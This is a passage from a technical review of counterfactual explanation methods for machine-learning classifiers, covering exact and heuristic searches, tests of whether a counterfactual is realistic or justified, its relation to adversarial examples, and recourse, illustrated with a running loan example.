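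With one two-valued feature, this takes as much work as enumeration, but with more features it can take less. If ten features have five values each, fixing one feature's value leaves 5⁹, or about two million, combinations of the other nine. If the lower bound on distance for that value exceeds the best distance found so far, the solver can discard all of these combinations at once. In the worst case, the bounds are too weak to discard much, and the search still takes exponential time.

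### MACE: asking whether a counterfactual exists

Both programs require a linear model. MACE extends exact search to trees, forests and neural networks by translating the model into a logical formula.

Suppose the lender replaces its score with a small decision tree. The tree approves employees with an income of at least 35 and self-employed people with an income of at least 50. Each path through the tree becomes one clause:

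- employee, income ≥ 35, y = granted; or
- employee, income < 35, y = refused; or
- self-employed, income ≥ 50, y = granted; or
- self-employed, income < 50, y = refused.

The commas stand for "and". The whole formula is true exactly when y is the tree's decision. Karimi and colleagues describe the clauses as joined by "and" in their main text, but the general procedure in their appendix correctly uses "or". Setting y to "granted" leaves the first and third clauses, which together describe every approved input.

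MACE then adds a second formula that is true when the distance from the original case is at most δ. Further formulas can require, for example, that age stays the same or does not decrease. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that handles logical formulas containing arithmetic, either returns an input that makes all the formulas true or proves that none exists.

One run of the solver shows only whether there is a counterfactual within δ. To find the nearest one, MACE runs it repeatedly, halving the range of possible distances each time. For the loan applicant, we can start with a range from 0 to 10:

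| δ | Is there a counterfactual within δ? | Range for the nearest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | yes | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1.25 | no | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| 1.875 | yes | 1.25 to 1.875 |
| 1.5625 | yes | 1.25 to 1.5625 |
| 1.40625 | no | 1.40625 to 1.5625 |

The lower end of the range comes from a proof that no counterfactual is that close. The upper end comes from a counterfactual the solver has found, which might be an employee with an income of 35.6. The nearest counterfactual is actually at a distance of 1.5, so the one found is slightly too far away, but the user knows that it is at most 0.16 further than necessary.

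MACE stops when the range is narrower than a chosen tolerance ε. It scales every distance to lie between 0 and 1, so a tolerance of 10⁻³ takes ten runs and a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ takes 17. The total running time depends more on how hard each run is than on the number of runs.

Neural networks make the runs difficult. A common component is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As a formula, this is

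(out = z and z ≥ 0) or (out = 0 and z < 0)

Each unit adds a choice between two cases, so 20 units allow up to 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. The solver can rule out many of them at once, but it may still have many left to check.

### What MACE found

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on the Adult, Credit and COMPAS datasets, which have 12, 14 and 5 features respectively. They treated Adult and Credit as loan decisions and COMPAS as bail decisions. For each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of ten units, then explained 500 refused cases per model. They measured distance with L0, L1 and L∞ (the size of the largest single change).

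MACE found a counterfactual for every case, as its design guarantees, and so did the nearest-record rule. The original version of feature tweaking, a heuristic for random forests, never returned an input with permissible values. A modified version found nothing on Adult and covered between 68% and 100% of cases on Credit and COMPAS. The integer program of Ustun and colleagues covered every case on Credit and COMPAS but at most 18% on Adult. That low figure reflects the software more than the method, because the released code didn't fully support Adult's categorical features.

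Where another method also found a counterfactual, MACE's was closer by an average of 70.2% on Adult, 75.4% on Credit and 21.1% on COMPAS. A 75% reduction means the person has to cover only a quarter of the distance. The averages depend heavily on which method MACE is compared with. Against the nearest-record rule, the reduction was 38% to 97% on Credit and only 1% to 8% on COMPAS. COMPAS describes 5,278 people by just five features, so most of them probably have a very similar counterpart who received the other decision. The comparison doesn't include the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues or any genetic algorithm, so it doesn't measure how far from optimal their results are.

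MACE's tolerance also greatly affected how close its counterfactuals were. For the decision tree on Credit under L1, they were 66% closer than the nearest record with a tolerance of 10⁻³, and 96% closer with 10⁻⁵. The looser setting evidently produced counterfactuals several times further away than necessary, which fits with GeCo's ability to find closer ones.

Karimi and colleagues also noticed that many of the nearest counterfactuals changed a person's age. For the random forest trained on Adult, they reran the search on the people affected, this time requiring age to stay the same.

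| Distance | Nearest counterfactual changes age | Average increase in distance if age must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 13.2% of cases | 9.0% |
| L1 | 20.4% | 100.3% |
| L∞ | 84.4% | 32.8% |

Some of the original counterfactuals required people to become younger. Karimi and colleagues conclude that the forest's predictions are strongly tied to age. The L1 result supports this well, because avoiding a change of age doubled the distance on average for a fifth of the people, and a poor search can't be the reason. The 84.4% under L∞ is weaker evidence. Once one feature has changed by a tenth of its range, age can also change by up to a tenth of its range without increasing the L∞ distance, so many of those age changes may have been unnecessary.

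Searches with these guarantees take longer. The table gives the range of average times per case at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, across the three datasets and distances.

| Model | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| logistic regression | 0.7 to 25 seconds |
| decision tree | 9 to 35 seconds |
| random forest | 17 to 108 seconds |
| neural network, 20 hidden units | 100 seconds to over 12 hours |

Karimi and colleagues write that their search took up to three hours on the neural network, but their table shows an average of 44,470 seconds, or about 12 hours, on the Adult dataset under L1 distance. The other methods needed at most 30 seconds. Twelve hours per applicant is impractical for a lender, and the network tested was tiny, with only 20 hidden units.

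### Larger neural networks

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, replace the logical formula with an integer program. Each ReLU gets a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If its input z must lie between L and U, where L is negative and U is positive, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

out ≥ 0, out ≥ z, out ≤ U × a, out ≤ z − L × (1 − a)

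When a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force the output to equal z. When a is 0, the first and third force it to be 0.

Tight values of L and U speed up the solver because they can determine in advance whether a unit is on or off. Suppose z equals income minus 40. If income can range from 0 to 100, the unit may be on or off. If the search only covers incomes from 25 to 35, z lies between −15 and −5, so the unit is always off and the solver can ignore it. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore start with a small region around the person's case and enlarge it until it contains a counterfactual. A binary search then finds the nearest one. On the same three datasets as MACE, they report times comparable to those of gradient methods, with full coverage and a guarantee on the distance.

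Much larger networks are still difficult for exact methods. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) used networks with 64 units per layer and between two and 32 layers. An exact solver with a time limit proved the optimum for 3,448 of 9,000 cases across four tabular datasets and three distances.

DASH is a heuristic with access to the network's weights and gradients. It tries changes to single features, follows the gradient from the most promising results, and keeps several candidates in different regions. Once it has a valid counterfactual, it tries to move that counterfactual closer to the original case. In 82.7% of the 3,448 cases with a proven optimum, its counterfactual was at most 1% farther from the original case than the optimal one. DASH took a median of 0.061 seconds across all 9,000 cases.

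This shows that a heuristic can come very close to the optimum, at least on cases that an exact solver can finish. The other cases may well be harder, and nobody knows how close DASH came on those, because Pal and colleagues could only compare it with other heuristics.

### Forests and other tree ensembles

Finding the nearest approval is easy in one decision tree but harder in a random forest, because a change that leads one tree to approve an applicant can lead another to reject them. If one tree approves only incomes above 45 and another only incomes below 40, they can't both approve the same applicant. Feature tweaking looks for a path to approval in one tree at a time, so the changes it finds may not alter the forest's decision or may be larger than necessary.

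In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) model all the trees together in an integer program called OCEAN. For each level of each tree, a yes-or-no variable records whether the counterfactual goes left or right. A tree with five levels of splits can have 32 leaves but needs only five of these variables. An ensemble of 100 such trees therefore needs 500, compared with up to 3,200 if each leaf had its own variable. Other constraints ensure that a single set of feature values fits all the chosen branches and that the desired class wins the vote.

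The tests of OCEAN used forests of 100 trees, each with up to five levels, and measured L1 distance on 20 cases from each of eight datasets. Feature tweaking's excess is its total distance divided by the optimal total. Times are average seconds per case.

| Dataset | Feature tweaking's excess | Feature tweaking, time | MACE, time | OCEAN, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.9 | 3.0 | 20.6 | 1.2 |
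| Credit | 10.2 | 29.4 | 41.3 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 4.5 | 22.7 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| German Credit | 4.8 | 16.3 | 19.0 | 1.2 |
| Online News | 31.7 | 10.1 | over 900 | 3.0 |
| Phishing | 1.4 | 11.0 | over 900 | 0.5 |
| Spambase | no valid result | – | over 900 | 2.7 |
| Student Performance | no valid result | – | over 900 | 1.1 |

On three datasets, feature tweaking produced counterfactuals that required at least ten times as much change as necessary, and it was also slower than the exact method. MACE, with a tolerance of 10⁻³, found counterfactuals 1.1 times as far away as the optimum on Adult and 1.2 times on Credit. The largest ratios can be misleading, however, because the optimal changes can be tiny. In a separate test on Online News, the average optimal distance was only 0.01, on a scale where moving one feature across its whole range is a distance of roughly 1, so a counterfactual 30 times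 as far away would still be a modest change.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) reduces the search to intervals of feature values. If a forest splits income only at 35 and 50, it treats all incomes between those values alike. The program, CPCF, therefore only has to choose one interval for each feature, and the nearest edge of that interval gives the distance. It uses constraint programming, in which a solver repeatedly removes options that conflict with the choices made so far.

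Across ten datasets, CPCF's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for forests whose trees contribute probabilities, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. These times include problem setup, which earlier studies usually left out. Excluding setup, the two were about equally fast. When each tree casts a single vote, a third exact method based on Boolean satisfiability was usually faster than both. MACE was fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons. Both CPCF and OCEAN can also stop early and return the best counterfactual found so far, with a lower bound on the optimal distance that limits how much closer a better counterfactual could be.

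### Doing the work in advance

All of these exact methods solve a new problem for each person. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) instead do most of the computation once per model. They convert the forest into a list of boxes. Each box specifies a range of values for every feature, and the forest makes the same decision for every point inside it.

The loan tree from the MACE example approves applicants in two boxes: employees with an income of at least 35, and self-employed people with an income of at least 50. The original applicant is 1.5 away from the first box and 2 away from the second, so the optimal counterfactual is the nearest point in the first box.

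A forest can have a huge number of boxes, so the program groups neighbouring boxes into larger ones, and groups those into still larger ones. If the nearest edge of a large box is further away than the best counterfactual found so far, everything inside it is too, and the program skips the whole box.

For forests of 100 trees with five levels, finding 1,000 counterfactuals took between 1.4 and 45 seconds, compared with between ten minutes and 12 hours for OCEAN. Preparing the boxes took less than a second on two of the five datasets and around nine minutes on the slowest. This preparation saves time overall after about 11 people on a diabetes dataset, where OCEAN needed 43 seconds per person, and after about 500 on a breast cancer dataset. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees, so preparation limits how large the forest can be.

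The same experiment measured three heuristics, including LIRE, which searches only regions that contain training data, and a version of DiCE that samples inputs instead of following gradients.

| Heuristic | Distance relative to the optimum | Cases without a valid counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| LIRE | 1.1 to 3.4 times | none |
| feature tweaking | 1.0 to 3.2 times | 41% to 93% |
| DiCE | 1.0 to 4.8 times | 1% to 17% |

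The ranges are averages for the five datasets. They are well below the ratios from 2021. The constraint programming paper cites both studies for gaps of more than tenfold, but the largest gap in this table is 4.8. For feature tweaking, the distance covers only the cases it solved, which are probably the easier ones. On COMPAS, its average distance matched the optimum to one decimal place, but it failed on 41% of cases. The two studies also used different implementations of feature tweaking and different versions of the COMPAS data, so there is no single figure for how suboptimal it is.

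Khouna and colleagues argue that such errors can be unfair as well as wasteful, since one person may receive nearly the smallest possible change while another is told to do far more than necessary. The averages in the table can't show how often this happens. DASH's results suggest that the gap depends on the heuristic, the model and the heuristic's access to the model, so the large gap for feature tweaking may not hold for other fast methods.

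### What a proof of optimality leaves open

A proof of optimality applies to one distance and one set of constraints. When Parmentier and Vidal required counterfactuals to resemble typical cases from the desired class, the average optimal cost rose from 0.03 to 0.56 on Credit but stayed at 0.01 on Online News. Both Credit figures are correct for their constraints, but the solver can't determine which constraints a lender should use. The objective can also concern a group instead of an individual. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe that looks for a small set of changes that many people can share. A shared change may not be the nearest one for any of them.

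Several counterfactuals may also tie as optimal. Parmentier and Vidal describe optimal explanations as deterministic and fully specified by their mathematical definition, but the definition gives a unique answer only if there are no ties. In the CPCF experiments, 22% of CPCF's counterfactuals on a breast cancer dataset resembled typical cases, compared with 26% of OCEAN's. Both programs minimised the same distance, so they presumably chose different counterfactuals among equally close ones. Two lenders with identical models and exact solvers could therefore give the same applicant different advice.

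The proof is also limited to the solver's version of the model, which may differ slightly from the deployed model. CPCF multiplies the forest's scores by a billion and rounds them to whole numbers. For the comparison with CPCF, the researchers tightened OCEAN's numerical settings to make its counterfactuals agree more closely with the original forest's predictions. Querying the deployed model can confirm that a counterfactual is valid, but it can't show whether rounding made the solver miss a closer one.

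Every exact method here needs the model's weights, rules or code. An outside auditor without them can't confirm that a lender's counterfactual is the nearest, or that the lender ran the solver on the model it actually uses. For models that aren't linear, Ustun and colleagues suggest fitting a linear model to the decisions around the person's case and running the integer program on that. An auditor could do this with queries alone and might find useful changes. But as Ustun and colleagues point out, finding none doesn't prove that the person has no way to change the real model's decision.

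## Does the nearest counterfactual describe a realistic case?

An exact solver can prove that no input closer than its counterfactual gets the loan, but not that anyone like the counterfactual exists. The usual distances add up changes feature by feature, so they don't measure how common or rare a combination of values is.

Suppose the lender's self-employed applicants borrow more when they earn more. In thousands of pounds, their typical debt is income/5 − 2, and every recorded debt is within 2 of that figure. The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 4 has the typical debt for that income. With employment fixed, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 50 with the same debt, at a distance of 2. But applicants who earn 50 owe between 6 and 10, so the lender has no record of anyone who earns 50 and owes 4. The nearest approved input that fits the records is an income of 60 with a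 debt of 8, at a distance of 5.

The more distant counterfactual resembles an approved applicant more closely but explains the model less well. It adds £4,000 of debt, which lowers the score, so a reader could easily conclude that the lender favours applicants with more debt. Also, an income of 50 with a debt of 4 is unusual but possible.

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, trace the problem to an assumption in the usual objective. Minimising squared prediction error plus squared distance is equivalent to assuming that counterfactuals are spread equally in every direction around the person's own case, then picking the most probable one given the target prediction. The calculation ignores the distribution of real cases. In their example, with a linear model and normally distributed data, all the likely counterfactuals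 can lie where real cases almost never occur.

### The same search produces adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the class the model assigns it. Wachter and colleagues, who had proposed explaining models' decisions with counterfactuals, described the result as "a counterfactual by a different name".

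For linear scores, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove that the two searches can return the same point. If w is the list of weights and m is the shortfall in the score, both DeepFool and the method of Wachter and colleagues with squared L2 distance change the input by

(m / ‖w‖²) × w

This is the straight line to the decision boundary. The match is exact only when the weight on distance shrinks to zero. The paper gives that weight as ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), but solving its equation gives zero.

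The number of features helps explain why the same calculation looks like advice in one setting and an attack in another. A small image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose a linear score gives each pixel a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by about 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the score by 0.4, and nobody would see the difference. The loan applicant needs the same 0.4 increase but has only two numerical features to change, so the changes are large enough to notice.

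Real image classifiers aren't linear, and researchers disagree about why they are so easy to fool. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* reviews several theories, including one in which models rely on patterns that do predict the class but that people don't use. The effect is easy to reproduce. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network to recognise digits with over 90% accuracy, then searched for a change to an image of a 9 that would make the network label it 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image that the network confidently labelled 7, though it was almost indistinguishable from the original 9.

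### What separates an explanation from an attack?

Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many features. They also argued that the altered images don't describe possible worlds because they fall slightly outside the space of real images.

*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) rejects both sparsity and realism as ways to tell counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, the sparsest possible change. Adversarial images can also exist in the world, since attackers have printed them, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier. Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the features mean. An applicant knows what income is, but a list of altered pixel values explains nothing to anybody.

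A counterfactual can serve as an attack even when its features are meaningful. In an example from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, a loan applicant gets approved by claiming to have two more pets than she does, and the number of pets is an easy feature to understand. A developer could use the same counterfactual to find a fault in the model, so the user's intentions don't determine whether it is an explanation or an adversarial example either.

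The paper proposes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual only needs to receive a different decision, right or wrong. If a digit classifier never made mistakes, a search could still find the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 9, but the result would really be a 9, so no attack would be possible. The paper also describes a lesser difference in distance. A counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original input, while an attack can still work from a little further away.

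Misclassification seems the best criterion for digits, where people can look at the image and agree on which digit it shows. It is much harder to apply to loans. If no self-employed person with an income of 50 and a debt of 4 has ever applied, nobody knows whether such a person would repay. Browne and Swift also point out that when a bank uses a model to decide who gets credit, there may be no independent right answer to compare the decision with.

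*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) counts an altered input as adversarial if no feature has moved by more than a small fixed amount. This criterion is convenient because a program can check it, but it would also label as adversarial a £100 increase that brings an applicant up to the required income, even though approval at the higher figure would be correct.

### Is the counterfactual connected to a real case?

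A model can return the desired decision even where its training data gives no basis for it. Suppose a random forest approves incomes of 50 or more, but a quirk in its trees makes it also approve incomes between 36 and 37, although no training case supports this. An applicant with an income of 30 would get 36 as the nearest counterfactual. This counterfactual is valid and the income is ordinary, but the approval results only from the quirk in the trees.

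Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a test for such accidents. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class, and the model predicts that class at every point on the path. With income as the only feature, a path from the counterfactual at 36 to an approved applicant at 55 must cross incomes that the forest refuses, so this counterfactual is unjustified.

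A program can't check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues use samples:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in another class. Draw a ball around the person's case that just reaches it.
2. Sample points evenly inside the ball and run the model on them. Keep those that get the same class as the training case.
3. Link any two kept points that are less than ε apart, where ε is the largest gap between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. Every point that a chain of links connects to the training case is justified.
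4. If some groups of points remain unconnected, sample a shell that reaches out to the next-nearest correctly classified training case, and see whether the new points connect them to it. Continue outwards until each group either reaches a training case or stops growing. Groups that stop growing are unjustified.

They ran this on the test portion of four datasets, using a 200-tree random forest for each. On the Boston housing data they also tried a support vector machine, which has a smoother decision boundary.

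| Dataset | Model | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing | forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing | support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism | forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The 0.05% for Iris is hard to reconcile with the next experiment, which used only cases with a share of at least 25% and still included some from Iris.

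That experiment tested what search methods return in these risky neighbourhoods. Growing Spheres returned a justified counterfactual for 63% of the selected Iris cases, 84% of those from Boston housing with the forest, and 94% of those from the recidivism data. LORE, which is designed to change few features, did better, with 70% on Iris and between 83% and 100% elsewhere. The searches therefore returned unjustified counterfactuals much less often than the 81% in the table might suggest. Their rate over all cases is probably even lower, since this experiment left out the safer cases. Iris contains only 150 flowers, so the worst figures come from very few cases.

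The test can miss a small pocket if it samples too few points, and it can link two regions that aren't connected if ε is too large. It also needs the training data, which an outside auditor rarely has.

Passing the test doesn't make a counterfactual realistic. Laugel and colleagues note that a logistic regression can't produce unjustified counterfactuals, because all points on one side of its boundary are connected. The same is true of the loan score with employment fixed. An income of 50 with a debt of 4 is justified as long as the lender has correctly approved one self-employed applicant, however different that applicant was.

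### Keeping the search near real cases

Limiting each feature to its recorded range takes almost no computation and rules out negative debts. It can't detect an odd combination, such as an income of 50 with a debt of 4, because each value is ordinary on its own.

A density term accounts for combinations of feature values by penalizing candidates that lie where there are few recorded cases. MOC's distance to the nearest record does roughly the same. However, someone has to decide how much extra distance from the original case to accept for a more typical counterfactual, and density estimates become unreliable when there are many features.

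FACE, which Rafael Poyiadzi and colleagues published in 2020, requires both the counterfactual and the path to it to lie in regions with many recorded cases. It links recorded cases that are close together, gives links through sparse regions more weight, and finds the chain with the lowest total weight from the person's case to a recorded one with the desired decision. For the loan applicant, the chain might pass through people with incomes of 40 and then 50, with debts rising too. The counterfactual is a real record, so it can't be closer than the nearest approved record, and it has the same privacy problem as the What-If rule.

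Other methods search inside a generative model, a program that has learned to produce realistic cases. REVISE and C-CHVAE both use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Like the autoencoder in NICE, a VAE compresses each case into a short code. The search changes the code, and the network's decoder turns it back into a candidate case for the classifier. If the decoder has learned well, every candidate looks realistic.

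A simple decoder for the loan data might take a single number as its code and always produce the typical debt for a given income, which is income/5 − 2. The score is then 0.02 × income − 0.05 × (income/5 − 2), or 0.01 × income + 0.1. It reaches 0.8 at an income of 70 and a debt of 12, which is a distance of 8 from the applicant. A richer code would allow some variation in debt at a given income, and the search would find a closer counterfactual.

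Searching this way doesn't by itself distinguish an explanation from an attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that C-CHVAE has the same objective as an attack that produces "natural" adversarial examples if both use the same generative model and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed.

Williams and colleagues change the distance instead. They treat the original case and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same data, with a number α between 0 and 1 setting how closely they are related. For normally distributed data with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary together, the counterfactual x′ then has

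mean μ + α(x − μ) and covariance (1 − α²)Σ

At α = 0, the original case has no influence. As α approaches 1, the measure approaches the Mahalanobis distance from x, which is small for changes that follow the pattern of the data and large for changes that go against it.

In the loan example, suppose self-employed applicants have an average income of 40 and debt of 6, with standard deviations of 15 and 3 and a correlation of 0.9. With α close to 1, the nearest approved input has an income of 61.4 and a debt of 8.6. About 22% of self-employed applicants would be at least as unusual as this input, compared with about 1% for an income of 50 and a debt of 4. The next table compares the results using the MAD-scaled L1 distance. All of them are on the lender's threshold.

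| Search | Income | Debt | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearest counterfactual | 50 | 4 | 2.0 |
| nearest within the recorded pattern | 60 | 8 | 5.0 |
| nearest under the data-derived distance | 61.4 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| one-number generative model | 70 | 12 | 8.0 |

The calculation is exact only for linear models and normally distributed data. Like the other remedies, it needs records or a good summary of them, so a method that uses it no longer works from predictions alone.

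### Realistic cases and feasible changes

A counterfactual can describe an ordinary person whom the applicant could never become. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) try to prevent this in *FCx* by training a variational autoencoder (VAE) to produce counterfactuals directly. The training loss rewards reaching the desired decision with small changes to few features, and penalises breaking rules such as "age can't fall". An algorithm also estimates from the data which features influence each other. The loss then encourages linked features to vary together across the counterfactuals and discourages unlinked features from doing so.

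The last part of the loss is the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much larger value marks an outlier.

Markou and colleagues compared FCx with ten other methods on four datasets. These are some of the results on Folktables, a large set of US census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

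| Method | Valid | Outliers | Obey the age rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCx | 100% | 80 | 91% |
| REVISE | 100% | 0 | 37% |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 0 | 27% |
| DiCE, random version | 93% | 0 | 8% |
| FACE | 100% | 0 | 4% |

REVISE, C-CHVAE and FACE produced no outliers, but most of their counterfactuals made the person younger. A dense region of the data contains people of all ages, so density does not show that age can only increase. However, the comparison favours FCx because it was trained on the rule that the table measures.

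The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that feasibility is guaranteed. Across the four datasets, 75% to 94% of FCx's counterfactuals obeyed the age rule or, on the law-school data, a similar rule for exam scores. For rules that link two features, such as "more education means a higher age", the range was 83% to 95%. A penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. GeCo repairs candidates that break such rules, and MACE excludes them with logical constraints, so there is little reason to accept a failure rate of 5% to 25% for rules this simple.

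The outlier measure has a weakness too. Markou and colleagues define it by comparing counterfactuals with one another, not with real cases, so a tight cluster of equally unrealistic counterfactuals would count as normal. The measure also slows training. On the Adult data, each pass took 41 seconds when it was added to the basic loss, compared with about 3 seconds when the sparsity term was added instead.

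### When a realistic explanation hides the model

Another concern with generative models is that the explanation may reflect the generative model more than the classifier. In the one-number decoder example, suppose a second lender ignores debt and uses the score 0.01 × income + 0.1. The two lenders' scores are identical on the decoder's line, so the search returns an income of 70 and a debt of 12 for both. This realistic explanation hides the fact that only the first lender penalises debt. A direct search reveals the difference, because with the debt left at 4, the first lender requires an income of 50 and the second requires 70.

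Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it resembles real cases in the desired class, and faithful if it resembles what the model has learned about that class. To estimate what the model has learned, they start from random inputs and repeatedly nudge them, with some noise, towards a higher raw score for the desired class. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real cases.

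ECCCo adds two terms to the usual search. One lowers the counterfactual's "energy", the negative of the raw score for the desired class. The other penalises inputs for which the model's output leaves other classes plausible. ECCCo needs gradients but no separate generative model.

The results below come from data on California house prices. The ordinary networks learned only to classify, while the energy-based ones also learned to generate realistic inputs. Lower values are better in both columns.

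| Networks | Search | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| energy-based | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| energy-based | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| energy-based | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE found realistic cases and ECCCo found strange ones. Altmeyer and colleagues take the strange cases as a warning about the networks that REVISE would have hidden. For the energy-based networks, the two methods found similar cases.

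The table shows that REVISE can halve implausibility with almost no gain in faithfulness. It doesn't show that a generative model makes explanations less faithful than a plain search, since REVISE scored slightly better on faithfulness than the method of Wachter and colleagues in both cases. ECCCo's lead on the ordinary networks is also modest, at about 9%, and the measure used is closely related to the energy that ECCCo minimises.

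Some classifiers may not have learned anything for a counterfactual to be faithful to in this sense. If we treat the loan score as the raw score for approval, its energy keeps falling as income rises, so the most "typical" approved applicant would have an unlimited income. Only the distance term and the range limits would stop the search from raising income further. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots for this kind of reason.

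In the doctoral dissertation *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) argues that pursuing plausibility "at all costs" is misguided because it can lead people to trust systems that don't deserve it. The alternative is to change the model until its faithful counterfactuals are also plausible. Counterfactual training does this by running a counterfactual search during training. It lowers the energy the model assigns to real cases in the desired class and raises the energy it assigns to the counterfactuals, which pushes later counterfactuals towards the real cases. It also uses unfinished counterfactuals, which differ only slightly from the original cases, as adversarial examples that the model is trained to resist.

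Altmeyer and colleagues tested this on nine datasets. Their headline result, a reduction in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. On three of the four real tabular datasets, the counterfactuals' average distance from real cases in the desired class fell by 10% to 11%, and on Adult it didn't change significantly. A second measure, comparing whole distributions, improved by 25% to 63% on all four. The models also became much more robust to adversarial inputs.

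However, searches found valid counterfactuals less often, with validity falling from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on the credit-card data. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the removal of nearby but unrealistic counterfactuals and say that longer searches can recover some of the loss. The method requires control of the training, so the lender can use it but an outside auditor cannot.

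## Will the decision change if a person follows the explanation?

A single query to the lender's model can confirm the statement "If you were an employee with an income of £35,000, the lender would have granted the loan." The statement is about a past decision, with everything else in the applicant's file unchanged. An applicant who takes a job because of it is also assuming that the lender will use the same model next year, and that the model will approve a file in which other details have changed too. Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision by acting on features they can change, and much of the literature treats the nearest counterfactual as poor advice for this purpose.

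### What the advice takes for granted

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists four assumptions that people make when they use a short list of features as guidance. All four can fail in the loan example.

One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to a particular action. "Earn more" can mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or changing jobs, and these affect other features differently. In the paper's example, a lender considers income and time in the current job. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job earns more but resets their time in the job to zero, and may still not be approved. An applicant who waits for a raise improves on both features, and may need a smaller raise than the one given in the explanation.

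Leaving a feature out of the explanation makes this worse. Suppose an employee with an income of 30 and a debt of 4 scores 0.7, and the lender writes that an income of 35 would have been enough, without mentioning that employment also counts. The applicant goes freelance and earns 40. Their income is now higher than the lender said was needed, but their score falls to 0.6, which puts them further from the loan.

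The distance is usually scaled by the spread of the training data, so Barocas and colleagues object to the assumption that it measures effort. They note that one lender might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and a competitor with $10,000. In the loan example, with a MAD of 10 for income, the nearest counterfactual is an employee with an income of 35, at a distance of 1.5. For a second lender with the same model but more varied applicants, and a MAD of 20, that counterfactual would be at 1.25. Staying self-employed with an income of 50 would be nearer, at 1.0, so this lender would advise the same person to do that instead.

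Effort also differs from one person to the next. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose asking people about their limits before the search begins. Hard limits rule out features that this person can't change, and soft limits give each remaining feature a weight for how difficult it is:

cost = Σ wᵢ × (change in feature i)

If the loan applicant cares for a relative and can't keep fixed hours, a hard limit rules out employment and leaves an income of 50, at a cost of 2. If the applicant could take a job but would find it hard, a soft limit, such as a weight of 2 on employment, raises the cost of the employee route from 1.5 to 2.5, so the search again recommends an income of 50. In experiments, hard limits could substantially reduce the validity and plausibility of the recommendations. Soft limits reduced them less, but the recommendations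 still sometimes involved the features people least wanted to change. Some people may have no route open to them, so the losses under hard limits aren't necessarily a fault of the search. A method that doesn't account for their limits will give them advice they can't follow.

The third assumption is that a feature matters only to this decision. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance would be foolish to keep the old one just because a lender rewards long employment. A higher income is also useful for much besides the loan, so a person might sensibly choose it over a change that is smaller by the lender's distance measure. A lender could take this into account only by learning about people's health, families and plans, which Barocas and colleagues regard as a serious invasion of privacy.

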